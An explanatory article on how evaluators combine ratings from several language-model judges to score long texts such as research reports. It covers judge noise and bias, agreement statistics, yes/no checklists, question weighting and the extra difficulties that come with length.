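# Combining ratings from several language model judges when evaluating long texts

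## How a panel of language model judges scores a text

A language model judge is a language model that an evaluator prompts to rate a text by a person or another model. The prompt contains the text, the writer's task and an instruction on what to rate. The judge returns a score, a label or a yes/no answer, often with a short explanation. In a panel, several judges rate the same text, and a rule combines their ratings into one number or verdict, the panel score. Evaluators use judges mainly for texts that have no single correct answer, such as research reports, essays and stories. Many of these are long. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, gathered 1,966 such texts averaging about 9,250 tokens (the word pieces in which language models process text), or somewhat under 7,000 words in English. In seven earlier collections for testing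 judges, the average lies between 94 and 446 tokens, so most of the evidence about judges concerns short texts.

Human ratings remain the standard for checking judges, but collecting them for long texts takes time and money. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, paid five experts about $31 an hour to compare reports on scientific questions. The experts took 45 to 50 minutes on average to read and rank three reports. Annotators for *ReportLogic* (2026), a study of the logical quality of research reports, earned about $28 per pair of reports, with three annotators on each pair. Lighter tasks cost less. Chen and colleagues spent about $2,260, or $3.50 a document, to have two annotators rate the structure, presentation and bias of each of 640 documents without checking every claim.

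*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges that cost between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens in April 2026. At those prices, reading a text of 9,250 tokens cost less than five cents, and a short answer adds little. The price difference between judges matters most when many judgments are needed. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had a judge check each research report against roughly 300 separate criteria. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used judges to decide which of 14,450 yes/no questions about financial reports were worth keeping. Each question applied to ten reports, so each judge gave 144,500 answers.

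### Why evaluators use more than one judge

A judge does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. Luan and colleagues ran one judge three times on a sample of their reports, with all the questions about a report in a single prompt. For 9% of 6,625 questions, one of the three runs differed from the other two. Answers changed more often for questions about insight (10%) than for questions about whether the report followed instructions (7%). In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, which used short texts, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between two answers 50 times over, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority.

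These two figures count different things. When one run in three dissents on a question, only a third of the answers to that question are dissenting, so the figure for the financial reports is about 3% on Yagubyan's measure. The remaining gap is little evidence of an effect of length, because Yagubyan deliberately picked pairs of nearly equal quality and shuffled their order between runs.

When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases, though the test covered only ten questions.

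An evaluator can average out this kind of noise by running one judge many times, but this doesn't remove consistent biases such as position bias, a tendency to pick whichever of two answers comes first (or second). Norman and colleagues measured position bias for their 21 judges on short chatbot answers, as how far the share of comparisons won by the first answer was from one half. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B was also among the most stable judges from run to run, so its stability did not indicate accuracy.

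Position bias cannot arise when a judge rates one report at a time, but other biases can. Chen and colleagues describe a 12,000-token answer to a computational chemistry question that covered many neighbouring topics but spent only a few sentences on the actual problem. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

A panel should help because judges from different developers should have different biases, which partly cancel when someone combines their ratings. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether the judges differ enough. By Yagubyan's account, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 as a single judge in 2023 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. Its verdicts followed human preferences well in aggregate but showed position bias and a bias towards long answers. G-Eval, from the same year, had the judge reason step by step before scoring. *A Survey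 on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) still listed reliability as a significant challenge. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed a panel of three smaller models in place of one large one. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, studied how far judges agree with themselves. The design of *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes tests of how often eight judges err together and what a jury of them gains. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that on short classification texts, nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones.

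### One report, five questions, three judges

Suppose an evaluator wants to score a research report of 9,000 tokens. In the vocabulary of the field the report is an item. The evaluator is interested in one dimension, a broad aspect of quality, in this case coherence. "Is this report coherent?" is a vague thing to ask, so the evaluator breaks it into five sub-dimension questions, each about one narrow part of coherence and each worded so that "yes" is the better answer:

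1. Does the introduction state the question that the report goes on to answer?
2. Does each section follow on from the one before?
3. Does the report use its key terms in the same sense throughout?
4. Is the report free of statements that contradict each other?
5. Does the conclusion follow from the findings in the body?

Three judges, A, B and C, each read the report and answer all five questions. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, their answers are:

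| Judge | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The evaluator can ask each judge the questions separately or all at once. In Autorubric, the open-source framework of Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), every judge receives every question in a separate call, to keep the answer to one question from influencing the next. Here that means 15 calls that each include the report, or 135,000 input tokens before any savings from caching. Luan and colleagues put all the questions about a report into one prompt, which here would take three calls and 27,000 tokens.

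We write y(i,j,q) for judge j's answer to question q about item i. If the report is item 1, y(1,B,2) = 0 because judge B answered no to question 2. With many reports, the answers form a three-dimensional array indexed by item, judge and question.

All three judges agree on questions 1 and 4. On each of the other questions, a different judge disagrees with the other two. The table doesn't show who is right.

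There are four common ways to turn such a table into a panel score. The evaluator can average the answers or take the majority answer to each question. A statistical model can give more weight to the judges it estimates to be more reliable. Or the evaluator can give the ratings to an aggregator model, a language model usually stronger than the judges, which produces the final rating.

Simple averaging and voting rest on three assumptions, and the more elaborate methods try to relax one or another of them. The first is that the judges make their errors independently. Three "no" answers to question 4 would then be good evidence of a contradiction in the report, but if all three judges misread the same ambiguous sentence, the panel has counted one mistake three times. Researchers call the tendency of two judges to be wrong on the same items error correlation.

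Averaging the ratings also assumes that the judges have no shared bias, meaning a systematic error in the same direction. If every judge rates fluent reports too high, the average is also too high, and adding a fourth judge with the same bias will not correct this.

The last assumption is that the judges' scales are comparable, so that a "yes" from A is as hard to get as a "yes" from C. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges check the same research reports against the same 931 yes/no criteria. For the reports of OpenAI's Deep Research system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an average weighted score of 0.620 and Gemini 3 Flash gave 0.771. Claude was the more severe judge here, where severity means a general tendency to rate low or answer no. Calibration adjusts scores so that a given value means the same as it would on the human scale.

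### Measures of agreement

Researchers check a panel score against a human reference, which is either the ratings that people gave the same items or the average or majority of those ratings. They also measure inter-judge agreement, which is how closely the judges agree with each other, whether or not they agree with people. The appropriate measures depend on the kind of rating. Human ratings may be yes/no labels, preferences between two texts, or Likert ratings, where the rater picks one of several ordered levels, such as from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (fully coherent).

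Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings. It replaces each score with its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. A value of 1 means the orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If people rank four reports 1, 2, 3, 4 and a panel ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, the correlation is 0.8. A severe judge that scores every report two points too low can still reach 1, because lowering every score equally doesn't change the order.

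For labels, the obvious measure is the share of cases in which two raters agree, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of two raters who both use one label 95% of the time. They would agree on about 90.5% of items even if they labelled at random, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the case of two raters:

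κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Judges A and B in the table agree on three of the five questions, so p_o is 0.6. Each says yes three times and no twice, so p_e = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 and kappa is about 0.17. Their 60% agreement is barely better than chance, although five answers are far too few to conclude anything about real judges.

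Kappa can also vary with the judge's prompt. When Verga and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with human labels on short factual answers, kappa ranged from 0.52 to 0.73 depending on the prompt's wording and examples.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more raters, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. Experts therefore often disagree about which long report is better, which limits how closely any panel can match them.

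Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and on ordered scales it can count a three-point gap as worse than a one-point gap. Haldar and Hockenmaier used it to compare three runs of the same judge on short news summaries and got 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79 for three models. By common convention, an alpha of 0.8 marks good agreement.

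The intraclass correlation is meant for numerical scores and gives the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or noise. Yagubyan uses the version that requires absolute agreement, so a constant difference in severity between raters lowers the value, though it doesn't affect Spearman's correlation. Researchers report the intraclass correlation either for a single rater or for the average of several, and the value for the average is normally higher. It was 0.76 for the average of the human scores that Chen and colleagues collected for their 640 documents.

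Macro F1 is commonly used when judges and people answer the same yes/no questions. For the label "yes", precision is the share of the judge's yes answers where people also said yes, and recall is the share of people's yes answers that the judge matched. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro F1 averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no" with equal weight, even if one answer is rare. If people answer yes to 90 questions out of 100, a judge that always says yes is right 90% of the time, but its macro F1 is 0.47.

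On research reports, three judges scored between 0.84 and 0.89 in the test by Huang and colleagues, and three judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76 in *ResearchRubrics* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro was a judge in both, scoring 0.89 in the first and at most 0.76 in the second. These scores therefore depend on the questions and the reports as well as on the judge.

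## Turning quality into yes/no questions

In the worked example, the five questions about coherence were already written. In practice someone has to write them, and a panel of judges cannot make up for questions about the wrong things. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that divides this work between people and a language model.

### From a dimension to a checklist

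People start by splitting a dimension into sub-dimensions. Lee and colleagues did this for SummEval, a collection of 1,600 short summaries of news articles with human ratings of coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency (whether the summary is true to the article). They split fluency, for example, into formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. When they had language models do the splitting, the models often confused one dimension with another, such as coherence with fluency, so they had people choose the sub-dimensions.

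People then write a few seed questions to cover the sub-dimensions, each worded so that "yes" is the better answer. One seed for fluency is "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" GPT-4o expands the seeds in two ways. In diversification, it writes questions that approach the sub-dimension from another angle ("Are all sentences complete, with no fragments or missing components?"). In elaboration, it writes more specific questions, such as one about the spelling of proper nouns. It always works from the human seeds, not its own additions, which keeps the new questions close to what people meant. Very narrow seeds tended to produce variants that missed the point, so Lee and colleagues kept the seeds moderately broad.

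Finally, GPT-4o filters the list. It removes questions where a "yes" would not mean higher quality, questions that belong to another dimension, and questions that repeat each other. For SummEval the numbers were:

| Dimension | Seeds | Diversification | Elaboration | Removed | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 23 |
| Consistency | 3 | 12 | 14 | 0 | 29 |
| Fluency | 4 | 11 | 24 | 4 | 35 |
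| Relevance | 5 | 5 | 21 | 5 | 26 |

The filter removed only 9 of 122 questions here, and 1 of 106 on Topical-Chat, a collection of single replies in conversations. It barely changed the average correlation with human ratings on SummEval, which was 0.479 before filtering and 0.482 after.

A judge answers every question on the final list, and its score for the dimension is the share of yes answers. With 15 yes answers to 20 questions, the score is 0.75. In the notation of the worked example, the score that judge j gives item i on a dimension with Q questions is

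S(i,j) = (1/Q) Σ y(i,j,q), summed over the Q questions.

The evaluator can trace a score built from yes/no questions back to the individual answers. In one published example, a language model judge answered yes to seven of eight questions about the naturalness of a chatbot's reply about a bad concert, for a score of 0.88. The only "no" was on whether each sentence related directly to the topic. Human raters had given the reply 3 out of 3. When asked for a single score from 1 to 5, the same judge gave a 2 with no explanation.

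In *Ask, Don't Judge*, Cho, Chawla and colleagues (2026) have a model write all the questions. Their method, BinEval, starts from the task prompt. According to a NotesByLex blog post about the paper, *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a model turns this prompt into a list of explicit requirements, then breaks each requirement into yes/no questions and groups the questions by dimension. The judge answers each question independently, and the score is again the share of yes answers.

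At the other extreme, people write all the criteria. For *ResearchRubrics*, three experts in turn wrote, revised and reviewed 20 to 43 criteria for each research task. The full set of 101 tasks took over 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per task. CheckEval uses the same list for every summary, whereas this approach requires a new list for each task. In return, a question about a particular law or cost can catch an omission that a general question about completeness would miss.

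### What CheckEval gained

Lee and colleagues tested their lists with 12 judges, from open models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4 Turbo. They compared the results with those of G-Eval, which asks the same judges for one score per dimension, from 1 to 5 on SummEval. Averaged over all judges and dimensions, Spearman's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.40 with G-Eval to 0.48 with the lists on SummEval, and from 0.43 to 0.56 on Topical-Chat. The correlations also varied less between judges on SummEval, where their standard deviation fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

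Most of the improvement came from judges that had handled the 1-to-5 scale badly. On SummEval, GPT-4o rose from 0.32 to 0.50 and Mistral-Small from 0.18 to 0.45, while GPT-4 Turbo rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. All 12 judges are old, and a current judge that handles a 1-to-5 scale well may improve little.

The gain also depended on the dimension. The following averages come from the correlations that Lee and colleagues list for each judge on SummEval:

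| Dimension | One score from 1 to 5 | Yes/no questions | Judges that did better with yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.44 | 0.57 | 12 of 12 |
| Fluency | 0.23 | 0.39 | 11 of 12 |
| Consistency | 0.48 | 0.51 | 5 of 12 |
| Relevance | 0.45 | 0.45 | 3 of 12 |

Relevance here means that the summary selects the important content of the article. This is a judgement about the summary as a whole, which is hard to break into separate checks. BinEval has the same weakness. NotesByLex reports that it had the best average correlation on SummEval (0.563, with Claude as the judge) but trailed G-Eval with GPT-4 on relevance. BinEval and CheckEval differ on consistency, where BinEval made its largest gain and most of CheckEval's judges did slightly worse than with a single score. The reason is unclear because both the judges and the questions were different.

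A long list of questions may not be necessary. When Lee and colleagues left out the questions GPT-4o added, the average correlation on SummEval was still 0.46. With three to five human-written questions per dimension, the method kept about three quarters of its improvement over G-Eval. The rest came from nearly a hundred further questions.

A checklist might help only because the judge gives more answers, which average out its noise. Lee and colleagues tested this by sampling G-Eval's score three times and taking the mean, which left the correlation unchanged at 0.64. The result is weak evidence against this explanation, because they ran the test on Topical-Chat with Mistral-Large, which reached only 0.65 with the checklist, so there was hardly any gain to explain.

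Yes/no questions did worst on some of the poorest texts. Replies that people had rated low for groundedness (the use of the facts supplied) got "no" on nearly every question, so their scores could not separate a bad reply from a very bad one. A graded scale did better on these replies.

Some of the remaining disagreement with human ratings comes from the questions rather than the judges. Three annotators answered the same checklists for 20 summaries. Their scores had correlations of 0.72 to 0.73 with the scores of three large judges, and 0.69 with the original human ratings from 1 to 5. So even people who answer the questions rank summaries somewhat differently from people who give an overall rating, although 20 summaries is a small sample.

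### How much of the agreement comes from the format

Lee and colleagues put more emphasis on inter-judge agreement, which can be high even if the judges are all wrong. Across all 12 judges on SummEval, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 with the checklist and 0.09 with G-Eval. The difference in Fleiss' kappa was smaller, 0.48 against 0.19.

Two judges can agree more easily on a yes/no answer than on a number from 1 to 5, so Lee and colleagues checked whether the format alone explained the checklist's higher agreement. They converted G-Eval's scores to 0 or 1, counting the middle value as 0 in one test and as 1 in another. On SummEval, kappa rose from 0.19 to 0.28 in both tests, about a third of the way to the checklist's 0.48. For the three largest open models, it rose from 0.16 to 0.46, compared with 0.67 for the checklist, so the format accounts for more than half of the difference for those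 models.

On Topical-Chat, the three judges closest to human ratings under each method agreed about equally well, with a kappa of 0.58 for the converted scores and 0.57 for the checklist. Lee and colleagues conclude that the format is not the whole explanation. Their figures support this for SummEval, but also show that comparing 0.48 with 0.09 overstates how much the questions themselves contribute.

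Even with the checklist, the smallest judges (7 to 9 billion parameters) agreed little with one another on SummEval (kappa of only 0.24).

### Yes/no or graded answers

CheckEval replaced one broad question with many narrow ones and, at the same time, replaced a graded scale with yes or no answers. Other studies vary the answer format more directly, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

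The evidence for yes/no answers on long texts comes from *ResearchRubrics*. Nine experts and three judges decided whether research reports satisfied, partially satisfied or did not satisfy each criterion. Macro F1 between judges and experts averaged 0.55 with all three options and 0.73 when the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

In this test, however, the researchers merged "partially" and "not" after the verdicts were collected, so nobody answered a yes/no question. The merger removes every disagreement between those two verdicts and also makes a high macro F1 easier to reach. If the three verdicts were equally common, a judge that guessed at random would score 0.33 before the merger and 0.50 after it. Much of the rise could therefore come from the measure itself. The merger lowered the scores of the three report-writing systems by 6 to 8 points but did not change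 their ranking.

Ro and Abbasi-Asl (2026) found in *RECITE* that GPT-4o agreed with experts more closely on graded scores than on yes/no verdicts. Language models revised clinical trials' eligibility rules, which averaged about 3,500 characters, and GPT-4o compared each revision with the one the trial had adopted. It scored the revision from 0 (no overlap) to 4 (fully equivalent) and also gave a yes/no verdict on whether it was acceptable. Ten experts rated 160 of the cases. Kappa between GPT-4o and the experts was 0.29 for the yes/no verdicts, while quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.69 for the scores.

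These two numbers are not directly comparable. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises a disagreement in proportion to the square of its size, so on a scale from 0 to 4, a 3 against a 4 incurs one sixteenth of the penalty for a 0 against a 4. With yes/no verdicts, every disagreement counts the same. Suppose the judge accepts only revisions that deserve a 4, and an expert accepts anything from 3 upwards. Even if they agree on the quality of every revision, they will give opposite verdicts on all those that deserve a 3.

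GPT-4o applied a strict standard. It accepted 20% of the revisions it had written itself, but gave 75% of them a 3 or a 4. Only 25% got a 4, so a revision apparently had to be close to perfect to count as "acceptable". If the experts were more lenient, that difference alone would have lowered the kappa for yes/no verdicts.

A third study, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), recommends a scale from 0 to 5, but it has no bearing on yes/no answers. Six judges and 12 graduate students rated 150 items, including short summaries and chatbot answers, on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The intraclass correlation between the judges' average and the students' average was 0.85, 0.81 and 0.84 respectively. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so they could make distinctions as fine between 0 and 5 as between 0 and 100. The study therefore compares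 ranges of numbers and doesn't test how many levels a rater needs. The best range also varied by dataset. The 0-to-5 scale did best on SummEval (0.58 against 0.46 for 0 to 10), and the 0-to-10 scale did best on the chatbot answers of MT-Bench (0.57 against 0.52 for 0 to 5), with only 25 items in each.

The remaining conflict probably comes from how much each question covers. In RECITE, a single yes/no verdict represented the quality of a whole text, so it could not record anything between good and bad. Adding up the answers to a checklist restores those gradations, since 25 questions allow 26 different scores.

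UniEval, an older method, illustrates the problem with broad questions. NotesByLex's *UniEval* describes it as BinEval's direct precursor. The method uses one yes/no question per dimension, such as whether a summary is coherent, and takes the probability of "yes" as the score. In the comparison by Cho and colleagues, its fluency scores had almost no correlation with human ratings.

Yes/no answers therefore suit narrow questions, and a graded scale suits a single overall verdict. It is still unclear whether a middle option helps on a narrow question. Testing this would require asking judges and people the same narrow questions with and without a middle option. The answer may also depend on length, because a long text can satisfy a criterion in one half and fail it in the other. Lee and colleagues name this case as a limit of their method.

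### Wording the questions and putting them to the judge

*ResearchRubrics* also tests changes to the wording of criteria. Short examples inside a criterion, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, raised macro F1 by 1 to 3 points. But when a language model rewrote the criteria with added qualifiers and examples, macro F1 fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56.

This looks like the opposite of the small gain that Lee and colleagues got from GPT-4o's additions, but the procedures differed. GPT-4o added questions to the human-written seed questions, which stayed unchanged, and human annotators found that over 90% of the expanded questions met the requirements. In *ResearchRubrics*, the model's versions replaced the human ones, so any shift in meaning directly affected the score. An evaluator who wants a model's help is safer asking for extra questions and checking them by hand.

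The next choice is whether to give a judge one question at a time or the whole list. Lee and colleagues grouped their questions by sub-dimension and asked several in each prompt. In a pilot, they had found no noticeable difference from asking them one at a time, but they give no figures. BinEval and Autorubric both have the judge answer each question independently. Asking questions separately adds little to the cost of judging a summary but can multiply the cost for a long report, as the worked example showed, so a proper test on long texts would be valuable.

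Separate calls keep the answers apart, but a judge can still use the wrong evidence, for instance by answering "no" to a question about coherence because of spelling mistakes. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) describes a check for this. A language model receives the judge's reasoning and the instructions for two dimensions, the one the judge was supposed to rate and another. It then searches the reasoning for evidence closely related to the other dimension but not to the intended one. This requires judges to write out their reasoning as well as their yes or no answers.

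### Weights and critical questions

CheckEval and BinEval give every question the same weight. InfoBench, an earlier test of instruction following described in *Prosa* (Malaquias et al., 2026), does the same by scoring an answer as the share of requirements it meets.

Weighting every question equally gives more weight to dimensions with more questions. If an evaluator averaged the answers to all 113 questions that Lee and colleagues use for SummEval, fluency, with 35 questions, would make up 31% of the total, and coherence, with 23, would make up 20%. Averaging within each dimension first avoids this. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, instead assigns each category a fixed number of points: 20 for task completion, 35 for explanation and reasoning, 30 for evidence and accuracy, and 15 for scope and applicability. Adding a question about evidence then changes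 how the 30 points are divided but not their total.

Lee and colleagues also tried to learn the weights of individual questions from human ratings. They fitted a linear regression to 20% of the SummEval summaries and repeated this with five different samples. With the learned weights, the average correlation with human ratings rose for two of the 12 judges and fell for the other ten, mostly by less than 0.02, so Lee and colleagues kept equal weights. The learned weights probably didn't help most judges because each dimension has 23 to 35 questions, many of them similar, and 320 summaries were too few to estimate a separate weight for each question reliably.

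This result concerns short summaries and long lists of minor checks. In a research report, one question can matter far more than another. Experts therefore gave each criterion in *ResearchRubrics* a weight between −5 and +5, with negative weights for faults such as false statements or digressions. The score of a report is

S = Σ w(q) m(q) / Σ w(q) over the criteria with positive weight,

where w(q) is the weight of criterion q and m(q) is 1 if the report meets it, 0.5 if it does so partially and 0 if it doesn't. Meeting a criterion with negative weight means committing the fault, which lowers the score. Criteria with weights of 4 or 5 in either direction are mandatory, meaning that a failure makes the report inadequate.

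The formula doesn't enforce this, because it only adds and subtracts. If a task has one mandatory criterion of weight 5 and ten optional ones of weight 3, a report that fails only the mandatory criterion scores 30/35, or 0.86. With equal weights it would score 0.91. Both scores look good, even though the report is inadequate by the experts' own definition.

If some questions are critical, the evaluator needs a rule that can override the sum. *AgenticFinBench* caps the score when there is a critical error. The drawback is that the whole score may then depend on one answer by a judge, and Luan and colleagues found that judges sometimes change an answer from one run to the next. A mistaken "no" to one of 20 equally weighted questions lowers the score by 0.05, but on a critical question it can give a good report a low score. Money for additional judges or repeated runs is therefore best spent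 on critical questions.

### Questions that overlap

One flaw can lower the score twice when two questions overlap, as questions 3 (consistent terms) and 4 (contradictions) can in the worked example. Suppose a report defines unemployment in two ways and so gives two different rates for the same year. A judge can fairly answer "no" to both questions, and the score drops from 1 to 0.6.

Such overlaps did no measurable harm on SummEval. Human annotators thought GPT-4o's filter should have removed one or two more questions per dimension, mostly because they repeated others. When Lee and colleagues removed these, the correlation for their best judge stayed at 0.549. In a list of 23 to 35 questions, one repetition changes the score very little, and since most of the questions touch on related flaws, the ranking of the summaries hardly changes. In a list of five, like the one above, each repetition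 shifts the score by 0.2.

The simplest remedy is to compare the questions with each other before use. Recursive Rubric Decomposition, another method that Malaquias et al. describe, repeatedly splits broad criteria into finer ones, removes those that overlap or conflict, and flags those that favor a weak reference model's answers. But the same mistake can still lead to a "no" on questions that look quite different, as with the two rates of unemployment. When scoring the answers, *AgenticFinBench* therefore penalizes each error only once, even if several questions touch on it. This requires the evaluator to identify the error behind each "no", so a panel must return more than ones and zeros.

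### Dimensions nobody thought to ask about

A checklist covers only what its makers considered. Adding judges does not fix this, because they all answer the same questions. *Auto-Prompt Ensemble for LLM Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for missing dimensions in cases where a judge and people disagree, and tests the idea on comparisons between two chatbot answers.

GPT-4o first judged 500 pairs and disagreed with the human choice in 92 of them. For each of these failures, GPT-4o proposed a dimension it might have overlooked, with instructions for rating it, and then judged the pair again with that dimension in the prompt. If the new verdict matched the human one, the dimension was kept; otherwise GPT-4o tried again, up to ten times. This produced 88 dimensions. The researchers discarded those that hardly distinguished between the two answers, which left 40. From these, they kept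 the 16 that corrected the most failures.

When the judge compares a new pair, each of the 16 dimensions counts as one vote. The votes replace the judge's original verdict only if one side leads by more than 4, which with 16 votes means at least 11 to 5. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, this method raised GPT-4o's agreement with people from 87.2% to 90.5%.

The threshold was essential. Without it, the 16 dimensions always determined the result, and agreement was 86.8%, slightly below that of the judge alone. Agreement rose from 71.6% to 87.8% on LLMBar, one part of the collection, but fell from 96.6% to 77.2% on the AlpacaEval part.

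The selection method may explain these losses. When a judge chooses between two answers, reversing a wrong verdict always makes it right. A proposed dimension could therefore pass the test just by reversing the judge's verdict, whether or not it captured what people had cared about. The researchers also ranked the dimensions only on cases the judge had gotten wrong, so making correct verdicts wrong didn't lower a dimension's rank.

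An evaluator of long reports can use the same idea more cautiously. They can look for missing questions in the reports where the panel score and the human rating differ most. Before adding a new question, they should also try it on reports where the panel and people already agreed.

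## What changes when the text is long

A yes/no answer can hide the fact that one half of a text is good and the other is poor. Lee and colleagues expect this to matter for texts only two or three times as long as their summaries and chatbot replies, which means texts of a paragraph or two, but they did not test this.

Suppose nine of a report's ten sections use the key terms consistently and one doesn't. If two judges are asked whether the report uses its key terms consistently, one may answer "no" because of the bad section and the other "yes" because of the nine good ones. The judges agree about every section and differ only in how many exceptions they allow before answering "no".

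Some questions are also harder for a long text to pass. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had language models write stories with a target of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model, o4-mini, to look for contradictions. The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced about 0.5 per 10,000 words. If contradictions occur independently at that rate, a story of 2,000 words has a 90% chance of containing none, and a story of 10,000 words has a 61% chance. A yes/no question about contradictions therefore favours short texts, even when long ones are written just as carefully. The paper avoids this by reporting contradictions per 10,000 words.

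Other qualities, such as consistency, repetition and the order of the sections, can be judged only from the whole document. A report can give a town's population as 12,000 in one section and 21,000 in another, and neither section would look wrong on its own.

### How well single judges do on long texts

The broadest test of judges on long texts is LongJudgeBench, the collection of 1,966 texts by Chen and colleagues. It combines six datasets, all with human references:

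| Dataset | Texts | Mean length in tokens | Human reference | Mean accuracy of the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 200 research reports | 18,013 | Scores from three experts | 0.65 |
| RealDeepResearch | 640 research reports | 10,131 | Scores from two annotators | 0.45 |
| SurGE | 164 surveys of computer science topics | 28,758 | Rankings by two experts | 0.56 (structure), 0.54 (content) |
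| WritingPreferenceBench | 526 creative texts | 3,509 | Preferences of professional writing evaluators | 0.58 |
| VerifyBench | 316 worked answers to problems | 3,053 | Right or wrong | 0.67 |
| MA | 120 medical reviews | 4,764 | Preferences of eight graduate students | 0.50 |

Chen and colleagues tested eight judges using seven models, with Qwen3-32B counted twice because it ran both with and without step-by-step thinking. They tested each judge in four settings: with only the task and the text, with a rubric (a list of criteria) added, with reference material such as a model answer added, and with both added. Mean accuracy over the 32 combinations of judge and setting was 0.564. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 0.674.

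Accuracy here usually means agreement with people about pairs of texts written for the same task. A judge is right about a pair only if it prefers the text people prefer, or gives a tie when they do. If people score two reports 71 and 72 and the judge gives both a 7, the judge is wrong. The chance level is only roughly 0.5, because a judge that picks one of the two reports at random is right half the time when the human scores never tie, but one that picks at random between the first report, the second and a tie is right a third of the time.

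Without a rubric or reference, GPT-4o-mini tended to score the better reports in RealDeepResearch higher, and its Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.35. Its accuracy was also 0.35, which looks worse than guessing, probably because ties and failed ratings both count as errors. GPT-5.2 had a more serious problem when it rated the content of surveys with reference material. Its correlation with the experts was −0.33, so including it in a panel would have pulled the average away from the experts' ratings.

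Reference material raised mean accuracy from 0.53 to 0.59 on the datasets that have any (WritingPreferenceBench has none). About three quarters of that gain came from VerifyBench, where the reference is the correct answer and the judge only has to check for a match. On the other datasets, accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.54. Rubrics helped with research reports, raising accuracy from 0.55 to 0.71 on DeepResearch Bench and from 0.42 to 0.48 on RealDeepResearch, but they lowered accuracy from 0.58 to 0.49 on the content of surveys and from 0.52 to 0.48 on medical reviews. Combining rubrics and references did slightly worse overall than references alone. More guidance doesn't always make a judge better, so evaluators have to test it on the kind of text in question.

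The relationship between text length and judge accuracy varied across datasets. Chen and colleagues sorted each dataset by length, split it into quarters and compared accuracy across them for the four strongest judges without rubrics or references. Accuracy tended to fall with length on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench, but on DeepResearch Bench it was highest in the second quarter. Some judges did better on longer creative texts, and the medical reviews showed no clear pattern.

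Even the decline on SurGE may have a cause other than length. One of the four surveys on each topic comes from a simple baseline system and averages 2,156 tokens, while the others average between 23,000 and 47,000. So the shorter pairs are mostly those that include the baseline's survey, and the surveys in those pairs may also be the easiest to tell apart.

The content of a long text can mislead a judge in ways that a short answer rarely could. For example, Qwen3-Max rated the chemistry answer far above the human score. The user had asked how to simulate an external electric field when the molecule's orientation is uncertain, but the answer explained the syntax of simulation software at length. In another case, a user asked about Streamable HTTP, a way of transmitting data that Anthropic had recently released. The answer ran to 14,000 tokens and mostly described an older streaming method.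 Qwen3-Max treated the two methods as the same and gave the answer 8.85, against a human score of 5.37. A panel will repeat the first mistake if its other judges also prefer rich-looking text. It is more likely to correct the second if one of its judges knows the difference between the two methods.

LongJudgeBench can't settle whether panels do better, because Chen and colleagues tested only single judges and left designs with several judges to future work.

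### Missing ratings

Some judges in LongJudgeBench returned no rating. Sometimes the prompt exceeded the judge's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. The four surveys on a SurGE topic total about 115,000 tokens on average, before any rubric or reference is added, and many models at the time had a limit of 128,000. At other times, the judge refused for safety reasons, mainly on research questions about criminal law.

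Small models can also fail by answering in the wrong format. In *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), three models trained specifically as judges gave invalid responses between 47% and 74% of the time when asked to score answers one at a time. The cause was probably the models' training rather than the length of the text, since they had mostly learned to choose between two answers.

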